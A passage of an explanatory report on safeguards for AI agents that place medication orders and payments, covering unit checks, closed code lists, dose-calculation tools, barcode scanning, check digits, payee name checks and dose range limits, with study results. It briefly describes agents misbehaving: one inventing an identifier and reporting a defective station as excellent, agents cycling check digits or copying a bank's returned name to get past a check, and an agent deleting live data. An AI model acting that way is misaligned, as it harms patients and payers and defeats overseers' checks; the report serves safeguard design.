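Checking dimensions (whether a quantity is a mass, a length or a time, for example) can also help a model correct itself. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes an agent that looks for physical laws and first has to work out the dimensions of each quantity involved. When the system checked these dimensions against reference material and allowed one revision, the success rate rose by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-4o mini had made errors such as treating a temperature difference as a time. All three are small models and none is current, but the trend suggests that stronger models need this check less.

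To catch 50 mg in place of 5 mg, software needs another number to compare it with. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a program that compares the quantities in a summary with those in its source. It first converts the quantities to a common form, then checks that their dimensions match. If they do, it flags the pair when

|log₁₀(q_s / q_e)| ≥ 1

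where q_s is the quantity in the summary and q_e the one in the source. For 50 mg and 5 mg, the result is exactly 1, so the program would flag them. It would pass Keller's 221 mcg in place of 100, which gives only 0.34. An ordering system could demand an exact match whenever the doctor has stated the dose, but not when the agent has to calculate it.

### Closed lists and the factory study

A closed list is the equivalent of a unit check for names and codes. The schema lists every value a field accepts, and software either rejects any other value or prevents the model from writing it.

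*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes why a factory might want a closed list of identifiers. An agent built on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, had access to a simulated aircraft-parts plant. When asked about defects at the bonding station, it searched the database for BOND-1, but the station's code was S4. The search found nothing, so the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In fact, the station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

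Chethan, who works at Siemens, then ran an experiment with six simulated plants, one each for aircraft parts, drugs, car parts, electronics, drinks and warehousing. Each plant had 12 analysis tools, and the agent got one question per tool, such as "What are the top failure modes at the bonding station?", which made 72 tool calls. In one version, the fields for codes accepted any text, while in the other they accepted only values from a list that the software drew from the plant's configuration.

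| Result | Any text | Closed lists |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 31 (43%) | 0 |
| Empty result | 27 (38%) | 0 |
| Correct result | 14 (19%) | 72 (100%) |

Most of the invented codes were sensible descriptions. The companion paper, *Template-as-Ontology* (2026), counts 18 synonyms such as "Bonding-Station", nine generic names such as "Line-1", and four near misses such as BOND-VOID-002, where the real code was BND-VOID-001.

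The 43% is hard to interpret because the table and Chethan's text conflict. In the table, the invented identifiers and the empty results are separate groups that add up to 72 with the correct ones. But according to Chethan's text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers produced the empty results, which would leave 27 calls unexplained. If the groups are separate and the empty results also came from invented identifiers, as the companion paper maintains, the true rate was 58 out of 72, or 81%.

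A larger problem is that the model was not given the valid codes in the free-text version. Nobody could infer from the words "bonding station" alone that the code was S4. Eleven of the model's 14 correct calls went to tools that needed no code. In the other three, it reused a code from earlier in the conversation that happened to be valid in the next plant as well. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of giving the model the codes from the effect of enforcing them. Chethan acknowledges that the experiment did not test simpler remedies, such as giving the model examples of valid codes.

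With closed lists, the software would have blocked any invented code, so the absence of invented codes is not really a finding. The agent also chose the right code each time, which is more informative. But it chose from short lists, mostly of six stations, and 72 correct calls in a row are still compatible with an error rate of about 4%. Chethan wrote the questions and tested no other model, so we do not know how often a frontier model would invent a code.

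#### Valid but wrong choices

Chethan's lists included a description of each code. If a developer listed only S1 to S6, the agent would have to guess which one was the bonding station, and five of the six choices would return another station's data. This could be worse than using BOND-1, because an empty result gives the agent or a reader some reason to be suspicious.

The same code can also mean different things in different places. S4 was the bonding station in the aircraft plant but the tablet press in the drug factory.

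A list also has to be up to date. When Chethan's software switched from the aircraft plant to the drug factory, it kept the old list of failure codes in memory and rejected three valid codes. In a hospital, an agent that could not find a new drug on an old list might choose the closest name. The schema should therefore let the agent answer that nothing on the list fits.

When a list is too long to put into a schema, such as a hospital's three million patient numbers, the tool can offer a search and then accept only a number that the search returned during the same task. This would stop invented numbers and most copying errors, but the agent could still choose the wrong patient when several are named Keller.

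Software can also let an agent submit an invalid value, then reject it and reply with the valid ones. In Chethan's system, an agent that asked for BOND-1 received the list of stations and tried again with S4. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes a similar reply to calls for tools that do not exist. Such calls fell from about 8% to under 1%, but the developers had also trained the model to recover from these errors, so the reply alone may have had a smaller effect.

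Neither method detects a valid value in the wrong place. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent calls one tool with arguments meant for another and they happen to fit, the result looks like any valid call.

#### When a strict schema lowers accuracy

Enforcing a stricter schema does not always improve accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured its effect on a standard test that compares the function and arguments in a call with the expected ones. Enforcement changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points for the Llama and Mistral models in the test, which already wrote every call in a valid format. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 78.6% to 100% for a Llama model with one billion parameters. It could convert a number written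 as text into a numeric value, but the paper classes an omitted call as a failure that enforcement does not fix.

Ray found that enforcing a schema can reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B created 200 calendar entries with each of two methods, and all of them were valid. The entries were correct 91.5% of the time when the prompt only asked for the format, but 48% of the time when software enforced the schema as the model wrote. Of the 104 wrong entries under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration.

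Ray argues that a small model has little spare capacity, so following the format leaves less for the task. The remedy is to let the model work out the answer without a required format and then put it into the schema. In a smaller experiment with four small models, 40.7% of answers were correct with this method, compared with 26.8% when the models had to write their answers straight into the schema.

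However, another small model, SmolLM2, did better with enforcement. Ray tested no model with more than three billion parameters. Larger models may well do no worse with enforcement, and a developer can easily check by running the same tasks with and without it and comparing the values.

### Meaningful names instead of codes

Anthropic's 2025 guide *Writing effective tools for agents*, based on experience with its own tools, reports that agents handle ordinary names much better than cryptic codes. Replacing random codes such as UUIDs with meaningful names, or even with numbers counting up from 0, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval because it invented less, though Anthropic gives no figures. The guide also recommends unambiguous field names, such as user_id instead of user, and error messages that explain how to fix the call.

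The advice to replace UUIDs with short numbers or names has a drawback for an agent that places orders for patients. A call with one wrong character in a UUID almost certainly fails. But if the tool numbers the search results 0 to 9 and the agent writes 3 instead of 2, it selects another patient. Short numbers may make errors less frequent, but they make each error much more likely to be accepted. Names are also risky because they aren't unique, and a search may return two patients named Keller.

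Anthropic suggests that tools let the agent choose between a short answer and a detailed one that includes the codes it needs for later calls. In its example, the short answer takes 72 tokens and the detailed one 206. The extra tokens are worth using for a medication order, because the agent can find the right patient by name and date of birth and then include the full record number in the call.

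### Moving the arithmetic out of the model

To set an infusion pump for a child, a nurse has to turn a dose per kilogram per minute into a rate in milliliters per hour:

rate (mL/h) = dose (mcg/kg/min) × weight (kg) × 60 / concentration (mcg/mL)

A 7 kg boy who needs 5 mcg/kg/min of dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure, should receive 2,100 mcg an hour. If the syringe contains 1,000 mcg/mL, the pump must run at 2.1 mL/h. A nurse usually has to dilute the drug first, which takes another calculation.

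In *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery*, Siebert, Ehrler and colleagues (2017) tested whether software could take over these calculations. Their tablet app, PedAMINES, shows the nurse how much of the drug to draw up, how to dilute it and how fast to run the pump. Twenty emergency nurses in Geneva treated a manikin simulating a patient just resuscitated from cardiac arrest. Each nurse prepared dopamine and then norepinephrine, one with the app and the other with a printed table of infusion rates. The researchers randomized which method each nurse used first.

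None of the 20 doses prepared with the app was wrong, compared with 14 of the 20 prepared with the table. The worst errors were with dopamine, for which five nurses prepared overdoses of twice to about 53 times the prescribed dose. Two of the nurses who made errors with norepinephrine arrived at the right dose by chance. The app was also faster. In the first round, nurses took an average of 128 seconds to prepare the drug with the app and 308 seconds with the table.

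This randomized trial found a large effect, which is unusually strong evidence for a safeguard. But the trial was small, and 20 correct doses cannot rule out an error rate of up to 14%. The app's developers also ran the trial and played the other members of the resuscitation team. The researchers told the nurses the boy's weight, so the trial did not test what happens when the app is given the wrong weight.

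The app works by removing the calculation, which should help whether a nurse or a model would otherwise do it. For an agent, the best arrangement is an ordering tool that takes the patient number, the drug and the dose per kilogram, then looks up the weight and calculates the dose itself. The agent in the Keller example could then no longer misread 62.5 as 625, multiply wrongly or add a zero while copying the result, because the tool would read the weight, do the multiplication and enter the result.

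A separate calculator would be less safe because the agent would have to copy the weight into it and the answer out of it. With either setup, the agent could still enter 16 mcg/kg instead of 1.6 or choose the wrong patient. The software can calculate correctly from a wrong input, as it did when it multiplied Lucca's 160 by the boy's weight.

#### Agents that write their own calculations

An agent can also write a short program for each problem and run it. The program does the multiplication, but the model still chooses the formula and units. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, compared this approach with a fixed procedure. The task was to read curves from 329 physics papers and convert them to standard units and definitions. A wrong conversion here can shift a result by several powers of ten without any sign of an error.

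The agent decided how to read each paper and wrote its own code for the conversions. The fixed procedure ran model calls and rules in a set order and used a built-in table of conversions. A curve counted as correct if it covered nearly the same range as the reference and at least 90% of its values were within a factor of two of the reference values. With Claude Fable 5, the agent got 52.6% of the curves right and the fixed procedure got 20.9%, although the researchers had refined the fixed procedure on some of the same papers.

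The comparison covers the whole process, including how each method read the figures, so it does not show that the agent converted values better than the table did. But in one example, the fixed procedure traced a curve correctly but left out a statistical correction described in the paper, which the agent applied. The papers used many different conventions, and nobody had written a rule for every one.

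The agent's freedom made it less consistent. When Yuan and Ramanathan ran it twice on the same papers, 7 of the 92 comparable results changed by about a quarter or more. The two largest changes came from different choices about the physical scenario and how to rescale the values. A hospital would not want a child's dose to depend on such choices, and can avoid this because the formula for a weight-based dose is the same for every patient. The agent's own code is more useful for unforeseen calculations, where someone can check the result before it takes effect.

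### Metric-only weights and syringes

A dose calculator still needs the right weight. Many hospitals record weights only in kilograms to keep pounds out of the calculation. ISMP classes this rule as standardization, in the middle of its hierarchy. The rule works best if the scale also shows only kilograms. If the scale shows pounds, someone has to convert the number and may copy it unchanged instead. Copying is probably how a toddler was recorded as weighing 25 kg in the case PSNet describes.

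Oral syringes marked only in milliliters work in a similar way. A teaspoon holds about 5 mL and a tablespoon about 15 mL, so a parent who confuses them gives three times the intended dose or a third of it. If the prescription and the syringe both use milliliters, the parent doesn't have to convert units or choose between spoons. But the parent can still draw up 5 mL instead of 0.5 mL.

The trial evidence for standardizing hospital drugs is less clear than the result for PedAMINES. Siebert and colleagues cite an experiment in which prefilled, color-coded syringes got drugs to a simulated patient 27 seconds sooner, but it covered only drugs that need no preparation. They also cite a study in which standard drug concentrations, combined with smart pumps that check the programmed dose, reduced infusion errors in children. That reduction cannot be credited to the concentrations alone, though they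 note that there is no conclusive evidence that smart pumps prevent errors.

Metric-only records help an agent the same way they help a nurse, by removing a conversion that either could forget. Software can also receive the weight and its unit directly from the scale. If a parent gives the weight in pounds, the record can keep the original "25 lb" beside the converted 11.3 kg, so that an agent or a pharmacist who doubts the weight can see what the parent reported. If the record had only 25 in a kilogram field, they couldn't see that the parent had reported pounds.

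## Barcode verification and other identity checks

An order for patient 4471920 may have been meant for patient 4471902. Schemas that require a unit with every dose and closed lists that exclude invented codes can't detect this error. Detecting it requires a second source of information about who the patient is, which in many hospitals is a barcode on the patient's wristband.

### How a scan catches an error

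In barcode verification, a nurse scans the patient and the drug, and software compares both with the order before the patient gets the drug. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe the usual steps:

1. The nurse logs in by scanning a badge.
2. The nurse fetches the drugs and compares their labels with the list of what is due.
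3. The nurse scans the barcode on each packet, then the one on the patient's wristband.
4. If something doesn't match the order, the software shows or sounds an alert. The nurse can correct the problem, or override the alert and give a reason.
5. The nurse gives the drug and records it.

A nurse who expects hydralazine may misread the name on a packet of hydroxyzine. The scanner reads a barcode, so the nurse's expectation cannot affect the result. The wristband and the packet are also separate from the order, so the software can check them against it. If the nurse has gone to the wrong bed, the software can detect that the patient number on the wristband doesn't match the one on the order.

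However, the scan doesn't check whether the order itself is correct, which is why it confirmed Pablo Garcia's 38½ tablets. It also misses an order that a doctor entered for the wrong patient, because the order is on that patient's list and matches when the nurse scans that patient's wristband.

### How much scanning helps

*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010) studied an academic medical center that was introducing barcodes together with an electronic record of each patient's doses. Observers watched staff give 14,041 doses on units with and without the new system, and the researchers reviewed 3,082 orders that staff had copied onto the list of drugs to give.

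| Type of error | Without barcodes | With barcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving a drug, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Potentially harmful errors, apart from timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying orders | 6.1% | 0 |

Potentially harmful errors fell by about one for every 67 doses. Doses given too early or too late also became rarer, but the rate of potentially harmful timing errors did not change significantly.

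Scanning may not explain all of the improvement. Copying errors presumably disappeared because orders now reached the nurse's list electronically, which would have happened without a scanner. The study was also a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, and it counted errors that could have harmed patients, not actual harm.

Reviews of the wider evidence differ on how consistently barcoding reduces medication errors. *Bar code technology and medication administration error* (Young, Slebodnik and Sands, 2010) found mixed results and no consistent fall in total errors. *Effects of bar code-assisted medication administration* (Hassink, Jansen and Helmons, 2012) found that most studies reported fewer errors, but that many did not check whether nurses kept scanning or whether the benefit lasted. *The effects of bar-coding technology on medication errors* (Hutton, Ding and Wellman,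 2021) found reductions in every study it included.

Some of the variation may come from how hospitals package drugs. Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, point out that most of the research comes from the United States, where pharmacies supply most drugs in single-dose packets. British wards mostly keep drugs in their original packs. Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration errors*, report that the share of doses with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8% when a Dutch university hospital introduced single-dose packets and scanning together. That is a much smaller fall than in the American study.

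In one analysis, samples containing the wrong patient's blood were less than a third as common in facilities that identified patients electronically as in those that did it by hand, though the facilities may have differed in other ways. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in support of scanning wristbands.

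### Spare wristbands

Scanning protects a patient only if the nurse scans the band on that patient's wrist. Koppel and colleagues found 15 kinds of workaround at five hospitals. Staff had made spare copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them on carts, doorjambs and supply cabinets. Some nurses wore copies on belt rings or around their sleeves. Others scanned one medication packet several times instead of scanning each packet once, so the scan could not detect a packet of a different strength.

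The researchers traced these habits to 31 causes, many of them faults in the equipment or in how the hospital had set it up. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some carts were too big for patients' rooms. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan the barcode.

In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of drug doses and 4.2% of patient identifications. Missing or unreadable wristbands accounted for 3,631 of the 6,035 patient overrides that the researchers could classify. They did not measure how many errors the workarounds caused.

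Barcode software will accept a scan of a copied wristband, even though the scan doesn't confirm who is in the bed. Some hospitals are trying to identify patients by physical features, which stay with the patient. Weatherford and colleagues mention medication carts that can require a scan of the veins in the patient's palm before releasing a drug. Privacy laws limit such systems in some places, and face recognition may be less accurate for Black patients.

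### Counting orders for the wrong patient

A bedside scan cannot catch an order placed in the wrong patient's record, so hospitals also need safeguards at the ordering screen. To test these safeguards, researchers first had to count wrong-patient orders, which doctors seldom report.

In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) used software to find "retract-and-reorder" events, in which a clinician cancels an order within ten minutes of placing it, then places the same order for a different patient within the next ten minutes. They investigated 223 of these events and confirmed that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders.

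With this measure, they estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. That was 58 per 100,000 orders, and about one inpatient in 37 had an order meant for someone else, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine wrong-patient orders a year at an average hospital.

Researchers who phoned clinicians soon after these errors found that interruptions explained 80.6% of them and clicking on a neighbouring name explained 10.6%. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) note in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that earlier focus groups and surveys had attributed the errors to neighbouring names.

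The same approach can find wrong doses. In 2018, clinicians in one large health system placed 5.5 million medication orders, then cancelled about 20,000 of them and reordered with a different dose. Some of these changes are harmless, such as insulin going from 29 units to 30. But a change from 3 units to 30 probably corrects an error, so a hospital could use this approach to estimate how often its clinicians make tenfold errors.

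The measure counts an error only if the clinician who made it notices and corrects it, usually before it reaches the patient. It is therefore poorly suited to agents, which may never detect their own errors. The search also leaves out computer-generated orders. If a hospital's software classes an agent's orders as computer-generated, the measured error rate could fall after the agent is introduced simply because fewer orders are counted.

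### Trials at the ordering screen

Adelman and colleagues then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three ordering screens. One group had to click to confirm the patient's displayed name, sex and age. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen opened, and the third had no extra step. Over 901,776 ordering sessions, clicking reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%).

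A doctor can click a button without reading it, as Lucca did with the Septra warning, but typing the patient's initials requires looking at the name or remembering it. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a similar 35% fall over eight weeks with retyping.

Retyping took clinicians in Adelman's study 6.6 seconds per session. A later trial by the same group found wrong-patient orders in about 90 of every 100,000 sessions. At that rate, retyping would prevent 36 of those 90 errors and take 183 hours in total, or about five hours per error prevented. The measure counts only errors that clinicians catch themselves, so they would have caught all 36 anyway. The real benefit depends on how many unnoticed errors retyping also prevents.

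The later trial tested whether allowing clinicians only one open record at a time reduces wrong-patient orders. US guidance had recommended this limit since 2016, and it should help if interruptions leave doctors in the wrong record. The trial randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of either one or four open records and covered 12.1 million orders. The rate of wrong-patient sessions did not differ significantly, at 90.7 per 100,000 with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit. But clinicians who could open four records usually had only one open when they ordered, so the trial is weaker evidence about doctors who keep several open.

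Udeh, Canfield and colleagues (2021), in *Association between limiting the number of open records in a tele-critical care*, also found no significant benefit from the limit. Weatherford and colleagues add that it led some clinicians to use a colleague's login or give verbal orders. The guidance no longer includes the limit.

More distinct patient names helped prevent mix-ups where a better screen had not. Many hospitals gave newborns temporary names, so a ward could have a Babygirl Jackson, a Babygirl Johnson and a Babygirl Jones. One neonatal intensive care unit added the mother's first name, so that Babygirl Jackson became Wendysgirl Jackson. Wrong-patient orders fell by 36%, although this was a before-and-after study. The Joint Commission has required distinct newborn names since 2019.

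*Evaluating serial strategies for preventing wrong-patient orders in the NICU* (Adelman, Aschner and colleagues, 2017) reports that wrong-patient orders in neonatal intensive care fell by 61% after hospitals gave newborns more distinct names, based on the mother's first name, and also made clinicians retype patient identifiers. Twins remain a problem because their names differ by only one digit, as in 1Wendysgirl and 2Wendysgirl.

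Photographs seem to help too. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that the odds of a retract-and-reorder event at one children's hospital system were 40% lower when the record had a picture of the patient.

### Check digits

A check digit is an extra digit that software calculates from the rest of a number and later uses to detect some errors in that number. Weatherford and colleagues report that US guidance recommends one in every medical record number, but rates the support for this as medium, a grade that can be based on expert opinion or common sense.

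The Luhn formula, which payment card numbers use, shows how this works. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. For Maria Keller's fictional record number, 4471902, the steps are:

| Step | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Double every second digit | 8 | 4 | 14 | 1 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
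| Subtract 9 if above 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 4 |

The bottom row adds up to 31. The check digit is 9 because that brings the total to 40, the next multiple of 10, so Keller's full number is 44719029. If an agent swaps the 0 and the 2 and writes 44719209, the software rejects the number because the total is 38, which is not a multiple of 10.

The formula catches any error in one digit and nearly every swap of two neighbouring digits. The only exception is a swap of 0 and 9, because the doubling step leaves both unchanged (9 doubled is 18, and subtracting 9 gives 9 again). Keller's number contains this pair, so 44710929, with those digits swapped, would pass.

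Check digits are particularly useful for twins with consecutive record numbers. The next number after Keller's is 4471903, whose check digit is 7. The full numbers, 44719029 and 44719037, differ in two places, so no single wrong digit can turn one into the other.

Check digits also catch about nine in ten randomly invented identifiers, because only one of the ten possible last digits is correct. In the earlier example, where a random identifier had a 30% chance of belonging to a patient, a check digit would cut that chance to 3%.

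If the tool replies only that the check digit is wrong, the agent may change the last digit until the number passes, which defeats the check in at most nine more attempts. The reply should tell the agent to fetch the number again from the record, and the tool should block the order after repeated failures.

A check digit can't detect that a valid number belongs to the wrong patient. If an agent picks the row for the other patient named Keller and copies 44719201 correctly, the number will always pass the check.

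### Names and bank accounts

Banks have the same problem when a payer enters a valid account number that belongs to someone else. British banks used to route transfers by number alone and ignore the name the payer typed. In 2020, the largest ones began checking that name against the account holder's, under a scheme called Confirmation of Payee. In the euro area, an EU regulation has required a similar check, Verification of Payee, since October 2025.

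In both schemes, the payer enters a name and an account number, and the receiving bank reports whether they match. If the name is close but not identical, the payer sees the account holder's actual name. After a mismatch, the payer gets a warning but can still send the money. The EU rules let business customers opt out when they submit payments in batches, which is how a company's AI agent might well pay invoices.

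The effect of these checks is harder to measure than that of retyping a patient's initials, because banks did not assign customers to them at random. The British scheme also began about a year after a voluntary code on refunding scam victims, so a change in losses would be difficult to attribute to either one. A name check should work best against mistyped numbers. It is weaker against fraud, because a scammer may persuade the victim to ignore the warning.

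The bank compares two sources if the user names the supplier and the agent takes the account number from an invoice, but if the agent takes both from a forged invoice, they may match perfectly. When the name is a close match, the bank's response gives the agent the name on the account. To finish its task, an agent could copy that name into the form and try again, so the payment tool should hold the transfer for a person to review.

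### What an agent's check has to compare

*Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2021) describes the first nurse its author watched using a new barcode system. The label on the drug was smudged, so the nurse copied the drug's details from the ordering system and pasted them into the barcode system, which then compared the order with itself.

An agent that works only through software has no wristband to scan, and it can read the patient's number, initials and birth date in whichever record it has opened. If it opened the record of the wrong patient named Keller and the tool requires the patient's initials, the agent will take them from that record and pass the check. Checking a number against the record it came from can reveal a copying error, but not whether the agent chose the right record.

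If p is the share of orders aimed at the wrong patient and m is the share of those that still pass the check, the share of wrong-patient orders that remain is

p × m

When both sides of the comparison come from the same wrong record, they always match, so m is 1 and the check can't catch the error. If the doctor's request includes a birth date, an unrelated patient has roughly a one in 30,000 chance of sharing it, assuming birthdays are spread evenly over 80 years. But newborn twins normally share a birth date, so m can still be 1 for the patients who are easiest to confuse.

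Retyping a patient's initials would probably help an agent less than it helped doctors. A doctor usually has a particular patient in mind, and typing the initials draws attention to the name on the screen. A photograph helps doctors for the same reason, but an agent has never met the patient. Distinct newborn names are more promising because they give the agent more information to match with the request. None of these trials included agents, so this comparison is a judgment based on how the safeguards work.

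#### Comparing the order with the request

The ordering tool can look up the name and birth date for the patient number in the call, then compare them with the doctor's original request. This works only if the request identifies a single patient. "Start Keller on levothyroxine" fits both patients named Keller, so the request form should add the full name and birth date when the doctor chooses the patient.

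Ordinary software should make the comparison, using a copy of the request that the agent cannot edit. Returning the name and relying on the agent to notice a mismatch would be riskier, because small and older models in Gurram's experiment often carried on after receiving data about a different patient. A second model could also make the comparison, but checking whether two birth dates match requires no judgment, so ordinary software can do it.

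An order can also be checked against the reason for it. Galanter, Falck and colleagues (2013) tested an alert that asked doctors for a diagnosis to match the drug, and it intercepted some wrong-patient orders. An agent could satisfy such an alert by entering "underactive thyroid" for a patient who doesn't have it, so the tool should look for a diagnosis that was in the record before the agent started.

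#### Binding the session to one patient

A hospital can also limit each session to a single patient's record. The doctor opens Keller's chart and starts the agent there, so the agent doesn't have to choose a patient, and the server rejects calls with any other patient number.

The failed trial of limiting open records did not test a restriction this strict. Doctors in that trial could still close one record, open the wrong one and order there, whereas a bound session cannot change patients. However, if an interrupted doctor starts the agent from the wrong chart, every order will go to the wrong patient, so the screen should show the doctor which patient the session is bound to.

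The same method suits databases. A key that worked only in staging would have kept PocketOS's agent from deleting live data, whatever the agent assumed about the volume. Requiring the agent to type the volume's name before deleting it would have been a weaker safeguard, because the agent could have looked up the name.

#### Scanning at the point of action

Software can't check a command against facts that aren't in any record. Suppose an agent sends a new infusion rate to pump 14, which the record lists as Keller's, but a nurse has moved the pump to another patient's bed. Every comparison inside the software would pass. If the pump accepts a new rate only after a nurse scans both the pump and the patient's wristband, the scans identify the patient now using the pump.

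The table compares these checks for four errors, assuming that staff use each check as intended:

| Check | Agent swaps two digits | Agent picks the other Keller | Doctor starts from the wrong chart | Drug or pump is at the wrong bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check digit | Nearly always caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Initials from the record the agent opened | May be caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
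| Name and birth date from the request | Caught, unless both match | Caught, unless both match | Missed | Missed |
| Session bound to one patient | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Scan of the patient at the bedside | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

An earlier scan could also catch the doctor's error. If a doctor at the bedside starts the agent's session by scanning the patient's wristband, the number comes from the person in the bed, and neither the doctor nor the agent has to select a record.

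## Range checks, hard limits and overrides

A nurse can scan the right patient and the right drug and still set the pump to ten times the right rate. Hospitals guard against this with range checks, in which software compares a number with its normal minimum and maximum. Ordering systems run the check when a doctor enters a dose, and smart infusion pumps run it when a nurse programs a drip. The pumps use a drug library, which lists the hospital's drugs with their standard concentrations and dose limits.

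A soft limit produces a warning that the nurse can override, while a hard limit requires the nurse to cancel the infusion or enter another number. Hospitals usually set the soft limit near the edge of the normal dose range and the hard limit further outside it.

### How wide the window is

Suppose the software accepts doses from L to H, and an error multiplies the intended dose d by a factor f. The overdose passes if f × d is no more than H. Since d is at least L, this can happen only if

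H / L ≥ f

If the highest allowed dose is less than ten times the lowest, software that enforces the upper limit will block any tenfold overdose of an allowed dose. It will also block any tenfold underdose if it enforces the lower limit.

Suppose a hospital's range check accepts levothyroxine doses from 25 to 300 mcg a day. It would stop a dose of 1,000 mcg for Maria Keller, the fictional patient who needs 100 mcg, but it would accept the 221 mcg that results from reading her weight in pounds as kilograms. Because the upper limit is 12 times the lower one, the check would also accept some tenfold errors, such as 250 mcg for a frail patient who needs 25 mcg.

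The share of f-fold overdoses that pass is 1 − log f / log(H/L), if doses are spread so that each doubling is equally common:

| Highest dose ÷ lowest dose | 2.2-fold overdoses that pass | Tenfold overdoses that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 51% | 0% |
| 10 | 66% | 0% |
| 20 | 74% | 23% |
| 100 | 83% | 50% |

A range check can therefore be excellent against misplaced decimal points and poor against confusion between pounds and kilograms.

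### Limits per kilogram

Dose limits set in milligrams have to be wide to cover children of different weights. Suppose a hypothetical drug has a normal dose of 10 to 20 mg/kg, and a hospital treats both 5 kg babies and 50 kg teenagers. Fixed limits would have to run from 50 to 1,000 mg, a 20-fold range. A baby who needs 75 mg could get 750 mg without a warning.

Limits per kilogram narrow the allowed range for this baby to 50 to 100 mg. The software now stops a dose of 750 mg, and even one of 165 mg, which is a 2.2-fold overdose.

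This protection disappears if the recorded weight is wrong. Suppose someone enters the baby's 11 pounds as 11 kg. At 15 mg/kg, the ordering system calculates 165 mg. The range check then divides 165 by the same 11 kg, gets 15 mg/kg and accepts the dose, although the baby would really receive 33 mg/kg. In general, if w′ is the recorded weight and r the dose per kilogram, the check calculates

(r × w′) / w′ = r

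The weight cancels out, so a weight error of any size passes.

A fixed maximum in milligrams catches some of these errors in heavier patients. If the teenager's 110 pounds were entered as 110 kg, the calculated dose of 1,650 mg would exceed the 1,000 mg maximum. For the baby, the software needs a second source to check the weight against, such as the previous weight in the record or the normal weight for the child's age.

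### Limits tested on a newborn ward

In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (2022), Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues tested a set of pump limits for a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki before the unit started using them. They began with 601 error reports that staff had made in 2018 and 2019. Of these, 21 concerned a wrong infusion rate, and 11 of the 21 explained how the error had happened. Six of the 11 were decimal errors, three in orders and three in pump programming. Five made the rate ten times too high and one made it ten times too low. In two other cases, staff had mixed up the rates of two infusions.

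The researchers then programmed pumps with correct and incorrect rates of four high-risk drugs for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg. They added twofold and fivefold errors to represent smaller deviations. For each drug, they set an upper soft limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which leaves room for rounding. They used no hard limits, because very sick babies sometimes need more than the usual maximum.

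| Rate entered | Test cases | Cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 32 | 0 |
| Ten times the usual rate | 32 | 32 |
| Five times the usual rate | 32 | 26 |
| Twice the usual rate | 32 | 12 |
| Another drug's rate | 98 | 24 |

The width of each window explains which multiplied doses got through:

| Drug | Usual doses tested | Soft limit | Limit ÷ lowest dose | Errors always caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
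| Heparin flush | 0.36 and 0.6 units/h | 0.66 | 1.8 | Twofold and above |
| Fentanyl | 0.5, 1 and 2 mcg/kg/h | 2.2 | 4.4 | Fivefold and tenfold |
| Norepinephrine | 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 mcg/kg/min | 0.55 | 5.5 | Tenfold |
| Dopamine | 2, 5 and 10 mcg/kg/min | 16.5 | 8.3 | Tenfold |

The perfect score for tenfold errors depends on starting from a usual dose. In one of the real reports, the order was for 0.03 mL/hour of norepinephrine, but the pump ran at 0.3 mL/hour. With the standard concentration and a 1 kg baby, that is an increase from 0.02 to 0.2 mcg/kg/min. The higher dose is well below the limit of 0.55 mcg/kg/min, so the new limits would have missed the error. The tenfold underdose would also have passed, because the test library had no lower limits.

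Most mix-ups between drugs triggered no alert because one drug's rate often gives an ordinary dose of another, or a dose too low to reach an upper limit. For example, a dopamine pump set to any of the fentanyl rates never gave an alert. Range checks are a weak safeguard against identifier errors for the same reason. If an agent orders a normal dose of hydralazine for someone who needs hydroxyzine, the dose passes the check.

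### What nurses did with the limits

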